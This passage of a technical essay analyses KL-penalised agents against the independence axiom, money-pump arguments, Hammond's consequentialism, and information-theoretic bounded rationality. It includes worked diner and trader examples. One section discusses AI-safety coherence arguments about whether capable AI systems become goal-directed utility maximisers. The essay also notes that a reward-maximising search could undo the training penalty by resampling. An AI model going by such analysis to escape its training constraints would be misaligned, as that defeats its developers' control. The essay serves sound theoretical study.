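At the start, the agent has a 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23 chance of reaching tails. Both the reward and the penalty for its choice there are multiplied by this probability in J, so the probability doesn't affect which choice is best. After tails, the penalty for having gambled is the same whatever the agent does next. So the agent's original plan, to settle with probability 0.73, is still the best policy.

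A penalty on the overall chance of each outcome wouldn't have this property. Suppose the kitchen tosses a fair coin. On tails it serves the diner chicken, and on heads the diner orders steak or chicken. The dishes have equal rewards, and the penalty compares the diner's chance of each meal with an even split. Before the toss, the best plan is to always order steak on heads, since that makes the overall chance of steak one half. Once the coin has landed heads and the same penalty is applied to the remaining lottery, the best plan is to order each dish half the time, so the diner changes their mind, as Wolitzky's diner did.

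Under J, the penalty applies to the order the diner places after heads. The diner's habit is to order each dish half the time, and this is also the best policy under J, both before the toss and after it. An agent can therefore break the independence axiom on the two-dish menu and still carry out its plans, which removes one common way to exploit it.

### Mixtures made by the world and by the agent

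The recursion and the cancellation of the world's probabilities come from the control literature. The claims about independence below are inferences from those results, not published theorems, but each can be derived in a few lines.

When the world runs a lottery that leaves the agent no further choices, the lottery's value under the recursion is its expected reward. If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it still prefers p after the world mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion, because mixing shrinks the difference in expected reward but keeps its sign. Preferences over these lotteries therefore satisfy independence, and the reward function is an ordinary vNM utility function over them. The ranking doesn't depend on β or the base policy, and doubling every reward leaves it unchanged.

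The result extends to lotteries over situations in which the agent must choose, provided it sees which situation has arisen before choosing. V then serves as the utility function, although it depends on β and the base policy. For example, the choice between the safe action and the original gamble is worth 0.78, so the agent would rather receive the safe payment of 1 outright than have the choice. An ordinary reward maximiser would be indifferent.

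The ranking is based on how much the agent values each lottery, which may differ from how often it picks each one. If the base policy took the risky action nine times in ten, the KL-penalised agent would take it 85% of the time, even though it values the gamble at 0.5 and the safe payment at 1. Mixing also changes how often the agent picks each action. With the uniform base policy, it picks the safe action 62% of the time. If a fair coin toss later cancels the payment on tails, whichever action the agent picked, that falls to 56%, because the difference in expected reward is halved.

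Independence fails when the agent does the mixing. The diner again has the two-dish menu, with equal rewards, an even habit and β = 1, but there is now a coin on the table that doesn't affect the diner's habit. The diner can end up with an even chance of steak or chicken in three ways.

| How the even chance arises | Penalty | J |
|---|---|---|
| The kitchen tosses a coin and the diner has no say | 0 | 0 |
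| The diner orders each dish with probability one half | 0 | 0 |
| The diner sees the coin land, then orders steak on heads and chicken on tails | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Always ordering the same dish gives a J of −0.693, whichever dish it is. If the coin on the table decides between the two dishes, J is the average of their values, which is also −0.693, as independence requires. But J rises to 0 if the diner randomizes 50/50 instead, which is the same violation of independence as on the two-dish menu.

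The same holds for any two policies at a single choice point. When a visible coin selects between them, the resulting J is the average of their two values. When the agent instead blends their action probabilities, J is higher by β times the mutual information between the selection and the action, which measures how well the action identifies the policy it came from. In the example, the order identifies the policy with certainty, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Galashov and colleagues prove a related inequality for a default policy that lacks some information, such as the agent's current goal. The expected penalty is at least the mutual information between the missing information and the action, given the information the default policy has.

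The distinction depends on where the designer draws the line between the agent and the world. An agent on a computer samples its actions with a random number generator. If the designer counted the generator's output as part of the situation, and the agent observed it but the base policy did not, each of the agent's actions would be certain given the situation. The diner in the second row would then incur the penalty in the third, with no change in behaviour.

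### Whether the axioms may treat them alike

In the vNM theorem, the mixture ap + (1−a)r is an average of two lists of probabilities, and the notation does not record who or what does the drawing. Anyone who applies the axioms to every lottery the agent can face therefore treats the two kinds of mixture alike. The theorem does not justify this, so the justification has to come from the modelling assumption described in the opening section, that the decision maker cares only about consequences.

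If the consequence is the meal, there is a good case for treating the second and third rows of the table alike. An even chance of steak is the same prospect whether it comes from the diner's own choice or from obeying a coin, and someone who values these at 0 and −0.693 cares about something besides food. We could include the coin and the order in the outcome, which would make the two rows different lotteries. But J would still not be linear, as Subramani and colleagues showed even for outcomes that are whole trajectories.

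The argument for independence based on changes of mind is harder to apply to the agent's own mixtures. In that argument, a decision maker sees a coin land and then reconsiders. The coin is a lottery supplied by the world, and for such lotteries J satisfies independence and the agent keeps to its plan. When the agent randomises over its own actions, it doesn't see the result and choose again before acting. If it could inspect the draw first, the draw would become a chance point, and the agent's next action would be a new choice with its own penalty.

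J is linear at chance points, so it fits well with Pitis's proposal, which requires independence only for lotteries that the world imposes. Accepting the proposal means giving up the claim that the axioms apply to every probability distribution over outcomes. Keeping that claim requires a reason why an agent's way of choosing should obey the same rule as the gambles it chooses between, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

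## A trader who tries to exploit the agent

Money-pump arguments are meant to provide such a reason by showing that an agent whose preferences break an axiom will, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free.

### What a money pump must show

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and one for continuity that he says is almost a money pump. He starts with a job applicant in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The applicant prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean who charges $20 per switch can get the applicant to make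 all three switches and end up with the original offer, $60 poorer.

As Gustafsson points out, this version isn't very convincing, because an applicant who knew which offers were coming would see where they led and stop after the first switch. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality, so a good money pump has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance and correctly predicts its own later choices. It must leave the agent with what Gustafsson calls a souring of something it could have kept, which is the same thing made worse in some way the agent cares about. The situation only has to be possible, because Gustafsson thinks that whether preferences are rational shouldn't depend on which situations the agent happens to meet.

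The agent also has to lose something it cares about. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and money in his examples stands for anything the agent wants more of. For a KL-penalised agent, we first have to decide whether the thing it wants more of is reward or J.

### The argument for independence

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers the gamble "B with probability p, otherwise C" to the gamble "A with probability p, otherwise C". This breaks independence. Gustafsson's pump runs as follows:

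1. The agent holds the gamble with B. Before chance decides the result, a trader offers to replace it with a slightly soured version of the same gamble, with no further offers to follow.
2. If the agent refuses and B comes up, the trader will offer to swap B for A.
3. The agent prefers A to B, so it would accept that swap. It knows this in advance, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking the gamble with A.
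4. The agent prefers the gamble with B to the gamble with A, even after a small enough souring. It therefore accepts the first offer.

The agent ends up with the soured gamble. Had it refused both offers, it would have done better however chance turned out.

The argument assumes that the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, that a strict preference is always worth paying some small amount for, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. Gustafsson also assumes what he calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

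Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, reaches the same conclusion without a trader. He imposes three conditions on a rule that specifies the acceptable options at each choice point in a decision tree. Under consequentialism, the rule must lead to the same consequences in any two trees that make the same consequences achievable. Under consistency, the acceptable options at a choice point must be the same whether we treat what lies ahead as part of the larger tree or as a separate problem. The rule must also cover every logically possible finite tree with consequences of the given kind. Together these conditions imply independence, and if the acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

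The KL-penalised agent meets the consistency condition, since it has no reason to abandon its plan after a chance event. But it violates consequentialism if we count meals as the consequences. In the restaurant that listed the same steak twice, as the main and as the special, the diner's habit was to order the main half the time, and the special and the chicken a quarter of the time each. Removing the main cut the diner's steak orders from 89% to 73%, although the diner could still order either meal.

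Hammond's framework allows for this in principle, because the consequences can include anything that ought to affect a decision, even the decision process itself. But then the rule must also cover decision trees in which the diner is certain to get "steak, ordered with probability one half", and no such tree can exist. Gustafsson has the same difficulty, and admits that he is making a substantial assumption when he treats his money pumps as possible, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the required order.

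On another reading of Hammond's conditions, an action counts as acceptable whenever the agent might take it. The tilted policy might take any action that the base policy might take, so if the base policy gives every action positive probability, every action is always acceptable. The agent then satisfies Hammond's conditions trivially, as would an expected utility maximiser who was indifferent between everything. This reading ignores how often the agent takes each action, which is all that the penalty affects.

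### Running the pump on the diner

Suppose the diner has an even habit on the two-dish menu, β = 1, and the rewards are 0.1 for steak and 0 for chicken. The diner then prefers certain steak to certain chicken, but prefers an even mixture of the two to certain steak. So it seems the trader could exploit the diner, with steak as A, chicken as B and steak again as C.

The trader has the kitchen toss a coin to decide the diner's meal, with chicken on heads and steak on tails. For a fee of 0.01, the trader will let the result stand. If the diner refuses to pay and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to swap the chicken for steak.

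The trader relies on J's values of 0.05 for the even mixture and −0.593 for certain steak. Those values apply to the diner's own choices, but here the kitchen does the mixing. A steak that simply arrives is worth its reward of 0.1, so if the diner refuses the fee, tails is worth 0.1. Heads leads to a choice worth 0.051 after the penalty, so refusing is worth 0.076 on average. Paying the fee gives the plain gamble minus 0.01, which is worth 0.04, so the diner would rather refuse.

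The pump fails because it requires the agent to hold the gamble with B as a lottery that the world will run, and the diner's preferences over such lotteries satisfy independence. Gustafsson's argument evaluates the agent by its own preferences, which here are given by J. It also relies on a mixture having the same value under J no matter who does the mixing, which is false.

Even so, the diner may pay the fee. If the habit is to accept half of all such offers, the diner accepts this one 49% of the time, so a patient trader could make money.

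### A hundred bad swaps

Suppose the trader stops using clever trees and offers the agent 100 swaps in a row. Each swap lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 and brings nothing in return. The base policy accepts half of all offers, β is 1, and the agent knows all of this from the start.

The tilted policy assigns a weight of exp(−0.01) to accepting and 1 to refusing, so the agent accepts each swap with probability 0.4975. Its expected total loss is about 0.50, and the chance that it refuses all 100 swaps is about one in 10³⁰.

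| Policy | Expected reward | KL from base policy, in nats | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −0.5000 | 0 | −0.5000 |
| Tilted policy | −0.4975 | 0.0013 | −0.4988 |
| Refuse every swap | 0 | 69.3 | −69.3 |

The agent has been money-pumped if we judge it by expected reward, since it has almost certainly paid, with full knowledge, for something it could have kept by refusing. It has still done as well as possible by J, because refusing a swap with probability 1 would save 0.01 but incur a penalty of 0.693 nats for diverging from the base policy.

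The entropy term causes the loss. The base policy is equally likely to accept or refuse, so the linear part of J, reward plus β · log π0, differs by only the 0.01 between accepting and refusing. An agent that maximised the linear part alone would refuse every swap.

The trader can earn more by raising the price, but the agent accepts less often as the price rises. The trader's average earnings per offer peak at 0.28β, when each swap costs the agent about 1.28β and the agent accepts 22% of the time. With β = 1, a hundred offers at that price earn the trader about 28. With β = 0.1, the most the trader can expect from a hundred offers is about 2.8.

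The base policy matters at least as much. If it accepted only one such offer in a million, the agent's total expected loss over 100 swaps at the original price would be about 0.000001. The trader is exploiting the base policy's tendency to accept such offers, which the penalty discourages the agent from dropping.

The agent would also rather lose 0.49 for certain than face the 100 offers, since facing them is worth −0.4988. That looks absurd to someone who cares only about reward, because the agent could refuse every offer and lose nothing.

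Gustafsson's principle is that it is irrational to knowingly give up something you care about for what you could have kept without giving up anything. This agent cares about reward, because J falls by 0.01 whenever the agent loses 0.01 of reward and nothing else changes. But refusing to trade also lowers J. So the agent is irrational under this principle only if we judge it by reward alone, or if we deny that it may care about its own action probabilities.

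Gustafsson gives grounds for the denial. Like Broome, he counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Refusing the swap with certainty and refusing it on an even chance therefore seem to be the same outcome, unless the difference in probability matters for some reason beyond the formula. If it doesn't, the 69.3 nats don't justify treating them as different outcomes.

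### Whether there are coherence theorems

People in AI safety have used money pumps to predict behaviour as well as to judge it. The argument, whose best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will give up things it values and get nothing in return, that very capable AI systems won't do this, and that they will therefore look like expected utility maximisers. Proponents often say that "coherence theorems" prove the first step.

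The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there are any such theorems. The vNM theorem gives the conditions under which preferences have an expected utility representation, and it isn't about losses. Neither is Savage's theorem, which is similar but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they concern whether an agent's beliefs obey the rules of probability and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer. Under this theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's arguments are for the relevant conclusion, but they rely on assumptions that a critic can reject.

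Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Such a person could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes it act against a preference.

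Gustafsson replies to this kind of rule in his book. He argues that once the egg is out of reach, its earlier availability gives you no reason to reject the egg minus a dollar, so breaking the rule then can't be irrational. He also builds a longer pump in which someone with preferences like these pays at the first step. Hammond's result is another possible reply, and probably the closest to the theorem that Thornley says is missing. It is a theorem about choices made over time, but it isn't about losses either, and anyone who rejects expected utility can reject consequentialism.

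The dispute over completeness doesn't help the KL-penalised agent, because J gives every policy a number (or minus infinity), so the agent can always compare two policies. Gustafsson's pump for the form of independence used above also doesn't assume completeness. Thornley's more general point that money pumps depend on assumptions does apply, because one of those assumptions is that only the resulting lottery matters, which is what is in dispute for J.

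### A pressure towards coherence

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker claim in reply to Rohin Shah. Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground may want exactly that series of twitches. He concluded that coherence arguments rule out no behaviour, so they can't show that advanced AI will pursue goals in any worrying sense.

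Grace agrees that coherence arguments rule nothing out, but argues that they can still make some behaviour more likely. Whether the twitching creature is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. In one of her examples, an assistant bot buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The bot might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two inconsistently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change.

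Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans remain incoherent after a very long time under it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), for which Grace was the main author, lists conditions for the pressure to have an effect. The agent has to be able to detect the problem and change its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to act on, and has to motivate it to become coherent.

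Whether the agent facing 100 bad swaps has a reason to change depends on what it wants. If it wants J to be high, it has lost nothing it could have avoided and has no reason to change. If it wants reward and merely behaves as J's optimum would, it is losing 0.50 unnecessarily and has a reason to stop. We can't tell which from J's formula, because the formula is part of the training process and need not describe what the trained system wants, if it wants anything.

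The agent may also face pressure from outside. Grace expects a similar force when a system's behaviour conflicts with its makers' preferences. A developer who cares about reward and sees the agent accept half of the bad swaps will want to lower β or find a better base policy, even if the agent is coherent by its own standards.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a loss that anyone would recognise, such as money or resources. For this agent, the loss is in reward, so the argument predicts that a capable agent would refuse the swaps. Grace's argument uses whichever evaluation the agent actually has, so it predicts a change in behaviour only if that evaluation is reward or if the makers' preferences prevail.

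### Choosing again after the draw

The next trade exploits the agent's randomising directly. On the two-dish menu with equal rewards, the diner orders each dish half the time, and J ranks this strictly above ordering either dish for certain. Suppose the diner has just ordered steak. A trader might offer to let the diner draw again for a fee, arguing that the diner now has certain steak but prefers an even chance of each dish.

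*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a mother in this position. She has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. The coin picks the daughter. The son points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. In Machina's view, the son has used up the risk he bore, but that risk still matters to what his mother should do now.

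The diner should also turn the trader down, though for a different reason. The preference for an even chance came from the penalty on ordering one dish with certainty. The diner didn't do that, so the penalty was zero, and the steak is now worth its reward. Drawing again would bring the same reward minus the fee. The diner can therefore ignore the past and still decline, or at least accept less often than under the habit alone, whereas the mother's refusal depends on a toss that is already over. Her refusal breaks Gustafsson's separability assumption unless "got the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "got the treat". That distinction is reasonable for her, since fairness is a good reason to care how the treat was allocated.

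Another difference is that the mother is happy to follow the result of a coin flip, whereas the diner would incur the full penalty of 0.693 nats for basing the order on a visible coin.

Suppose now that steak has a reward of 1 and chicken 0, so the diner can draw a worse dish. With the even habit and β = 1, the diner orders chicken 27% of the time. Each time, the trader offers to change the order to steak for a fee of 0.5. The diner knows about the offer from the start, and the habit is to accept half of these offers. The result depends on whether the penalty applies to the new choice.

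| What the penalty covers | Orders steak at first | Switches after ordering chicken | Expected fee | Expected reward after fees | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trader | 0.73 | – | 0 | 0.73 | 0.620 |
| The first order only | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.781 |
| Both choices | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.704 |

Judged by reward, the diner sometimes pays 0.5 for a steak they could have ordered for free. But the trader's offer benefits the diner in both cases when judged by J, because it lets them get more steak at a smaller penalty. Always ordering steak at the start would give a J of only 0.307.

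If the penalty doesn't apply to the second choice and the trader charges nothing, the diner can avoid the penalty. They follow the habit for the first order, which has zero divergence, and then change every order of chicken to steak. The meal is then always steak, and J rises to 1, the highest possible reward. A designer who wants the penalty to limit behaviour has to apply it to every later opportunity to revise.

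The diner does lose by J in one version of the example. Suppose the penalty compares the diner's final orders, after any changes, with the habit. The best plan is then to order steak 73% of the time and keep the chicken otherwise, which gives a J of 0.620. But if the diner reconsiders after ordering chicken and looks only at the reward, they pay the 0.5 fee and switch. Their final order is then always steak, and J, still measured on final orders and with the fees subtracted, falls to 0.17.

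Foresight only partly protects the diner. A diner who knows they will switch does best to order steak immediately, for a J of 0.307. They would gain 0.31 if the trader stayed away, so they should be willing to pay nearly that much to keep the trader away, even though they could get the same benefit for free by turning down the swap. Judged by J, this is a money pump. It works because the diner plans by J but reconsiders by reward, and a diner who used either standard throughout would be safe from it.

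### Keeping to a plan

So the last version of the trade would fail against a diner who kept to the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this response to money pumps in general. According to the post, Hammond showed that independence follows from consistency over time together with consequentialism. The post argues that an agent can avoid exploitation by keeping consistency over time and giving up consequentialism. It calls this resolute choice, following the philosopher Edward McClennen. A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree once, picks the best plan, and carries it out without re-evaluating.

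Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom, makes a similar case with a married couple. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston over Atlanta. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. The couple decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the likelier outcome already serves Bob's interests so well.

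Garrabrant combines people's interests with a geometric average of their expected utilities. If Alice and Bob count equally, this ranks plans by the product of their expected utilities. These invented utilities give the pattern he describes. Alice's are 1 for Atlanta and 0.5 for both Boston and California, and Bob's are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.3 for Boston and 1 for California.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
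|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

If the job falls through, a trader may offer to let them pay a penny to move to Boston instead of Atlanta. Garrabrant says they will refuse. They chose their policy in advance, and it included Atlanta as part of a fair deal that also included California.

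Critics reply that the couple could treat "Atlanta after the job fell through" as a separate outcome with its own utility, which would make them ordinary expected utility maximisers. Others say that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which would leave both better off. Garrabrant answers the second point by assuming that no efficient compensation is possible for a decision this large.

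The couple need a firmer commitment than the diner. The chance of the job is a lottery outside their control, so they violate independence where the KL-penalised agent satisfies it, and Gustafsson's pump works on them unless they can bind themselves. If they expect to give in and move to Boston, they will pay beforehand to lock in Atlanta. Predicting their later choices and planning around them doesn't protect them, because Gustafsson designed his pump for agents who do this, and they lose money by paying for the lock. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that such planning also protects against money pumps, and it does protect against the simpler kind, in which the agent pays for one plan and then pays again to abandon it.

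Gustafsson also argues against resolute choice. If the couple prefer Boston once the job is gone, he would say that following the plan means acting against their preference when they choose. If adopting the plan changes their preferences, the need to change them counts against the old ones. If the plan removes their ability to deviate, it gives them an option that wasn't in the original decision problem, and the trader could be dealing with people who lack that option. And if they care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, he thinks this is irrational, since their reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

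A trained policy seems able to avoid some of this. Training selects the whole policy in advance, so following it later doesn't require resisting temptation. The system samples each action with the probability that training gave it, and no separate process evaluates the result and prefers a different one. A language model's later words do depend on its earlier ones, so it can correct what it has already written. But standard training penalises the whole reply, so the penalty covers both the original words and the corrections.

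This most resembles Gustafsson's option of removing the agent's ability to deviate. He objects that a system that can't be exploited because its policy is fixed may still have preferences that would make a freer agent exploitable. That objection is fair, but whether the policy stays fixed matters more for predicting what the system will do.

It may not, because the penalty is part of the training objective and nothing subtracts it while the system is running. An agent that can plan, or a program that searches through the agent's possible actions, needs some way to compare those actions. If it compares them by reward alone, it will undo the randomising that the penalty produced. It could do this simply by drawing several actions from the tilted policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. With two draws from the diner's policy, the chance of steak rises from 73% to 93%, and with five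 it exceeds 99.8%. Two draws reduce J from 0.620 to 0.49, if we still measure it by the final order. An agent that maximises J therefore has a reason not to take the second draw, while one that maximises reward would take as many as it could.

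## The penalty as a cost of thinking or as insurance against a wrong reward

Each draw takes an agent time and energy, which gives it a reason to stop drawing. The KL penalty might represent this kind of effort. If so, the log π term, which makes the same steak worth less when the diner was more likely to order it, may have an ordinary explanation. Another proposal treats the penalty as what the agent gives up for protection against a reward that could be wrong.

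### Deriving a cost from choice probabilities

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start from how often an agent does things and work back to how much it wants them. They place three conditions on the utility of one event given another:

- Utility is a real number.
- Utilities add. The utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, up to a constant.
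- A more probable event has a higher utility.

They then prove that if utility depends only on the conditional probability P, it must equal β · log P plus a constant, for some positive β. This is because probabilities multiply where utilities add, and the logarithm is the only increasing function of P that turns products into sums.

To get J from this, suppose the agent follows π0 before it thinks. Its utility for each action is then β · log π0. A new goal adds the reward r, so its utility becomes r + β · log π0, which is the function u from the two-dish menu. Ortega and Braun show that the choice probabilities that match a utility function maximise expected utility plus β times their entropy. With u as the utility, that sum is J.

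Ortega and Braun's later paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), interprets the penalty as physical work. In its example, a gas particle is in a box whose size represents the agent's uncertainty. Shrinking the box to a fraction p of its volume takes at least −kT · log p of work, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the box, which corresponds to choosing between two equally likely options, takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The paper extends this analogy to decision-makers in general. But computers use far more energy than this minimum, and a designer who sets β for a language model isn't measuring energy use.

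The result depends mostly on the third condition. Someone who slightly prefers steak to chicken, and therefore always orders steak, chooses chicken with probability zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so chicken has no real-valued utility. The conditions therefore exclude an ordinary reward maximiser. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, defend this by treating a preference as a tendency to repeat a choice. They consider expected utility theory too strict because it requires the same choice every time. That is a reasonable way to describe behaviour, but it assumes that choice is probabilistic, so it can't show that an agent has good reason to randomise.

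### Choosing by trial and error

The 2015 paper also gives a concrete model of the cost. Imagine looking for the longest straw in a huge pile. Measuring every straw is hopeless, so you pull out straws at random until one is long enough. Ortega and colleagues make this precise with rejection sampling:

1. Draw an option from the base policy.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward.
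3. If you reject it, draw again.

The option that passes has exactly the distribution of the tilted policy. Suppose the diner has an even habit, β = 1, and rewards of 1 for steak and 0 for chicken. Steak always passes and chicken passes with probability 0.368, so each draw ends the search with probability 0.684. The search takes 1.46 draws on average and ends with steak 73% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues measure the difficulty of the search by the logarithm of the average number of draws, which is 0.380 here. They split this into the average difficulty of the individual options and the KL divergence. Steak has a difficulty of 0 and chicken a difficulty of −log 0.368, or 1, for an average of 0.269. The remaining 0.111 is the divergence of the tilted policy from the habit, so the KL term is less than a third of the total. The rest is the reward in another form, because Ortega and colleagues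 define an option's utility as its difficulty with the sign reversed, plus a constant.

*Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?* (Ortega, 2024) gives a newer version of the derivation that replaces the individual difficulties with arbitrary numbers and treats these as utilities. This does not affect the mathematics, but a designer's rewards then measure search difficulty only if the agent searches with an acceptance rule built from those rewards.

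The logarithm is harder to justify. If habit makes a million dishes equally likely, finding one particular dish takes a million random draws on average, while the KL divergence is only 13.8 nats. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, point out that the amount of work depends on the method of search. Checking options one at a time is slow, but in a sorted list you can discard half of them at each step and find one among a million in about 20 steps.

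Gottwald and Braun therefore allow any cost that rises as the agent concentrates its probability on fewer options. The KL divergence is a special case in which splitting a decision into stages leaves the total cost unchanged. With other costs in a large family, splitting the decision can lower the total. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the KL divergence may be the lowest cost any strategy could achieve, in which case the actual cost of thinking may be much higher.

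A diner who loses utility with each draw and takes this into account doesn't follow the tilted policy. Suppose each further draw lowers the diner's utility by c. After drawing chicken, the diner can accept it or keep drawing until steak comes up, which takes two more draws on average. If c is below 0.5, the diner keeps drawing and always gets steak. If c is above 0.5, the diner takes whatever comes first and gets steak half the time. No value of c makes 73% the uniquely best chance of steak. This diner is an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose outcomes include the number of draws as well as the meal.

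### Whether the cost is part of the outcome

Suppose instead that thinking uses resources in proportion to the KL divergence. The diner who follows the tilted policy uses 0.111 of these resources before ordering. A person can care about energy as well as food, so it is natural to count the energy used as part of the outcome. The utility of "steak after using 0.111" is then 0.889.

J is the expectation of this utility. J was also an expected utility when the outcome included the probability with which the diner ordered the dish, but "steak, ordered with probability one half" could never be a certain outcome. A diner could get "steak after spending 0.111" for certain by using up the energy and then being given steak. The diner can therefore have preferences over all lotteries of meals and expenditures, and these preferences can satisfy independence. J is still curved in the diner's choice probabilities,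 but only because the expenditure rises in a curved way as the policy moves away from the habit. A factory owner with ordinary preferences can likewise face costs that rise faster than output.

The log ratios in the KL divergence assign a cost of 0.380 to steak and −0.620 to chicken, as if ordering chicken gave some energy back. That can't be right, because the diner has already spent the energy when the final draw selects a dish, and the amount spent is 0.111 whichever meal arrives. So a cost that depends on the whole distribution can be part of a single outcome, as long as the agent has incurred it by the time the outcome is drawn.

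This interpretation makes sense of several earlier cases. Ordering steak on heads and chicken on tails carries a penalty because it takes some processing to read the coin and match the order to it. When the menu listed the same steak twice, always choosing the main course meant resisting the habit of sometimes ordering the special. An agent that accepts half of a hundred bad swaps avoids 69.3 nats of thinking about trivial amounts.

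*Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) has a similar model, but the effort goes into carrying out a choice. The decision maker must make an effort to bring about the outcome they want, and the disutility of this effort is subtracted from the utility of the result. From conditions on this disutility, the paper derives a family of choice rules. One is the multinomial logit, a standard economic formula for how often people pick each option. It is also the tilted policy for a uniform base policy. Mattsson and Weibull's working paper, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), adds that the value of a choice is adjusted for the number of options. J with a uniform base policy has this property too, since a menu of a hundred equally good dishes is worth no more than a menu of one.

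Mattsson and Weibull's decision maker cares about effort, so effort is part of the outcome. Ortega and colleagues reject this treatment for the effort of thinking. An agent that maximised reward minus a penalty for thinking would face a new optimisation problem, which would need its own penalty for thinking, and so on without end. In their account, the agent tries to maximise reward alone, runs out of resources at a moment it can't predict, and acts on what it has found so far. It only looks to an outside observer as if the agent were trading reward against a penalty.

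If that is right, the agent has ordinary vNM preferences with r as the utility function, and J describes how far it falls short of them rather than what it prefers. The agent facing the bad swaps then does lose by its own standard, because it lacked the resources to do better.

Either way, the agent's resource use has to depend on the KL divergence, and for most fine-tuned language models it doesn't. A network does the same amount of computation for each token however far its probabilities are from the base model's. The computation used in training depends on the number of steps and the size of the model, and it isn't repeated with each reply. The proposal better fits methods that repeatedly sample from an unchanged model, because they use more computation to move further from the base model. It gives a reason for the penalty only when an agent's resource use depends on the divergence in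 this way, and it gives such an agent a preference over outcomes only if the agent cares about the resources it uses.

### An adversary who alters the rewards

Insurance against a wrong reward doesn't depend on the agent's resources. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) shows that an agent that uses J to make a single choice acts as if playing against an imaginary adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to agents that act over many steps and to other kinds of divergence.

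The agent picks a policy π. The adversary sees π, but not which action the agent will draw from it, and subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the reward of each action x. A negative Δ(x) raises the reward. The adversary has to pay the agent for these changes, at a price that grows exponentially with the size of the reductions. The agent's expected total is

Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − Δ(x) ] + β · [ Σ π0(x) · exp( Δ(x)/β ) − 1 ]

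The adversary makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each Δ(x) to zero gives π(x) = π0(x) · exp(Δ(x)/β), and therefore

Δ(x) = β · log( π(x) / π0(x) )

With these values the exponential terms add up to 1, so the price is zero. This leaves the expected reward minus β · KL(π‖π0), which is J.

This is an example of convex duality, the fact that a smooth convex curve is the upper edge of all its tangent lines. The KL divergence is convex in the agent's probabilities, and each choice of Δ corresponds to one tangent. J subtracts the divergence, so at each policy it equals the smallest of a set of ordinary expected utilities, each with r − Δ plus a constant as its utility function.

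For the diner with rewards of 1 and 0, β = 1 and an even habit, the tilted policy orders steak with probability 0.731. The adversary's best response is:

| | Steak | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Amount subtracted, Δ | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| Altered reward | 0.620 | 0.620 |

The altered rewards are equal, so the diner is indifferent between the dishes. These rewards are also the local utilities at the tilted policy, which were equal for the same reason. Ortega and Lee relate this indifference to Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own strategy.

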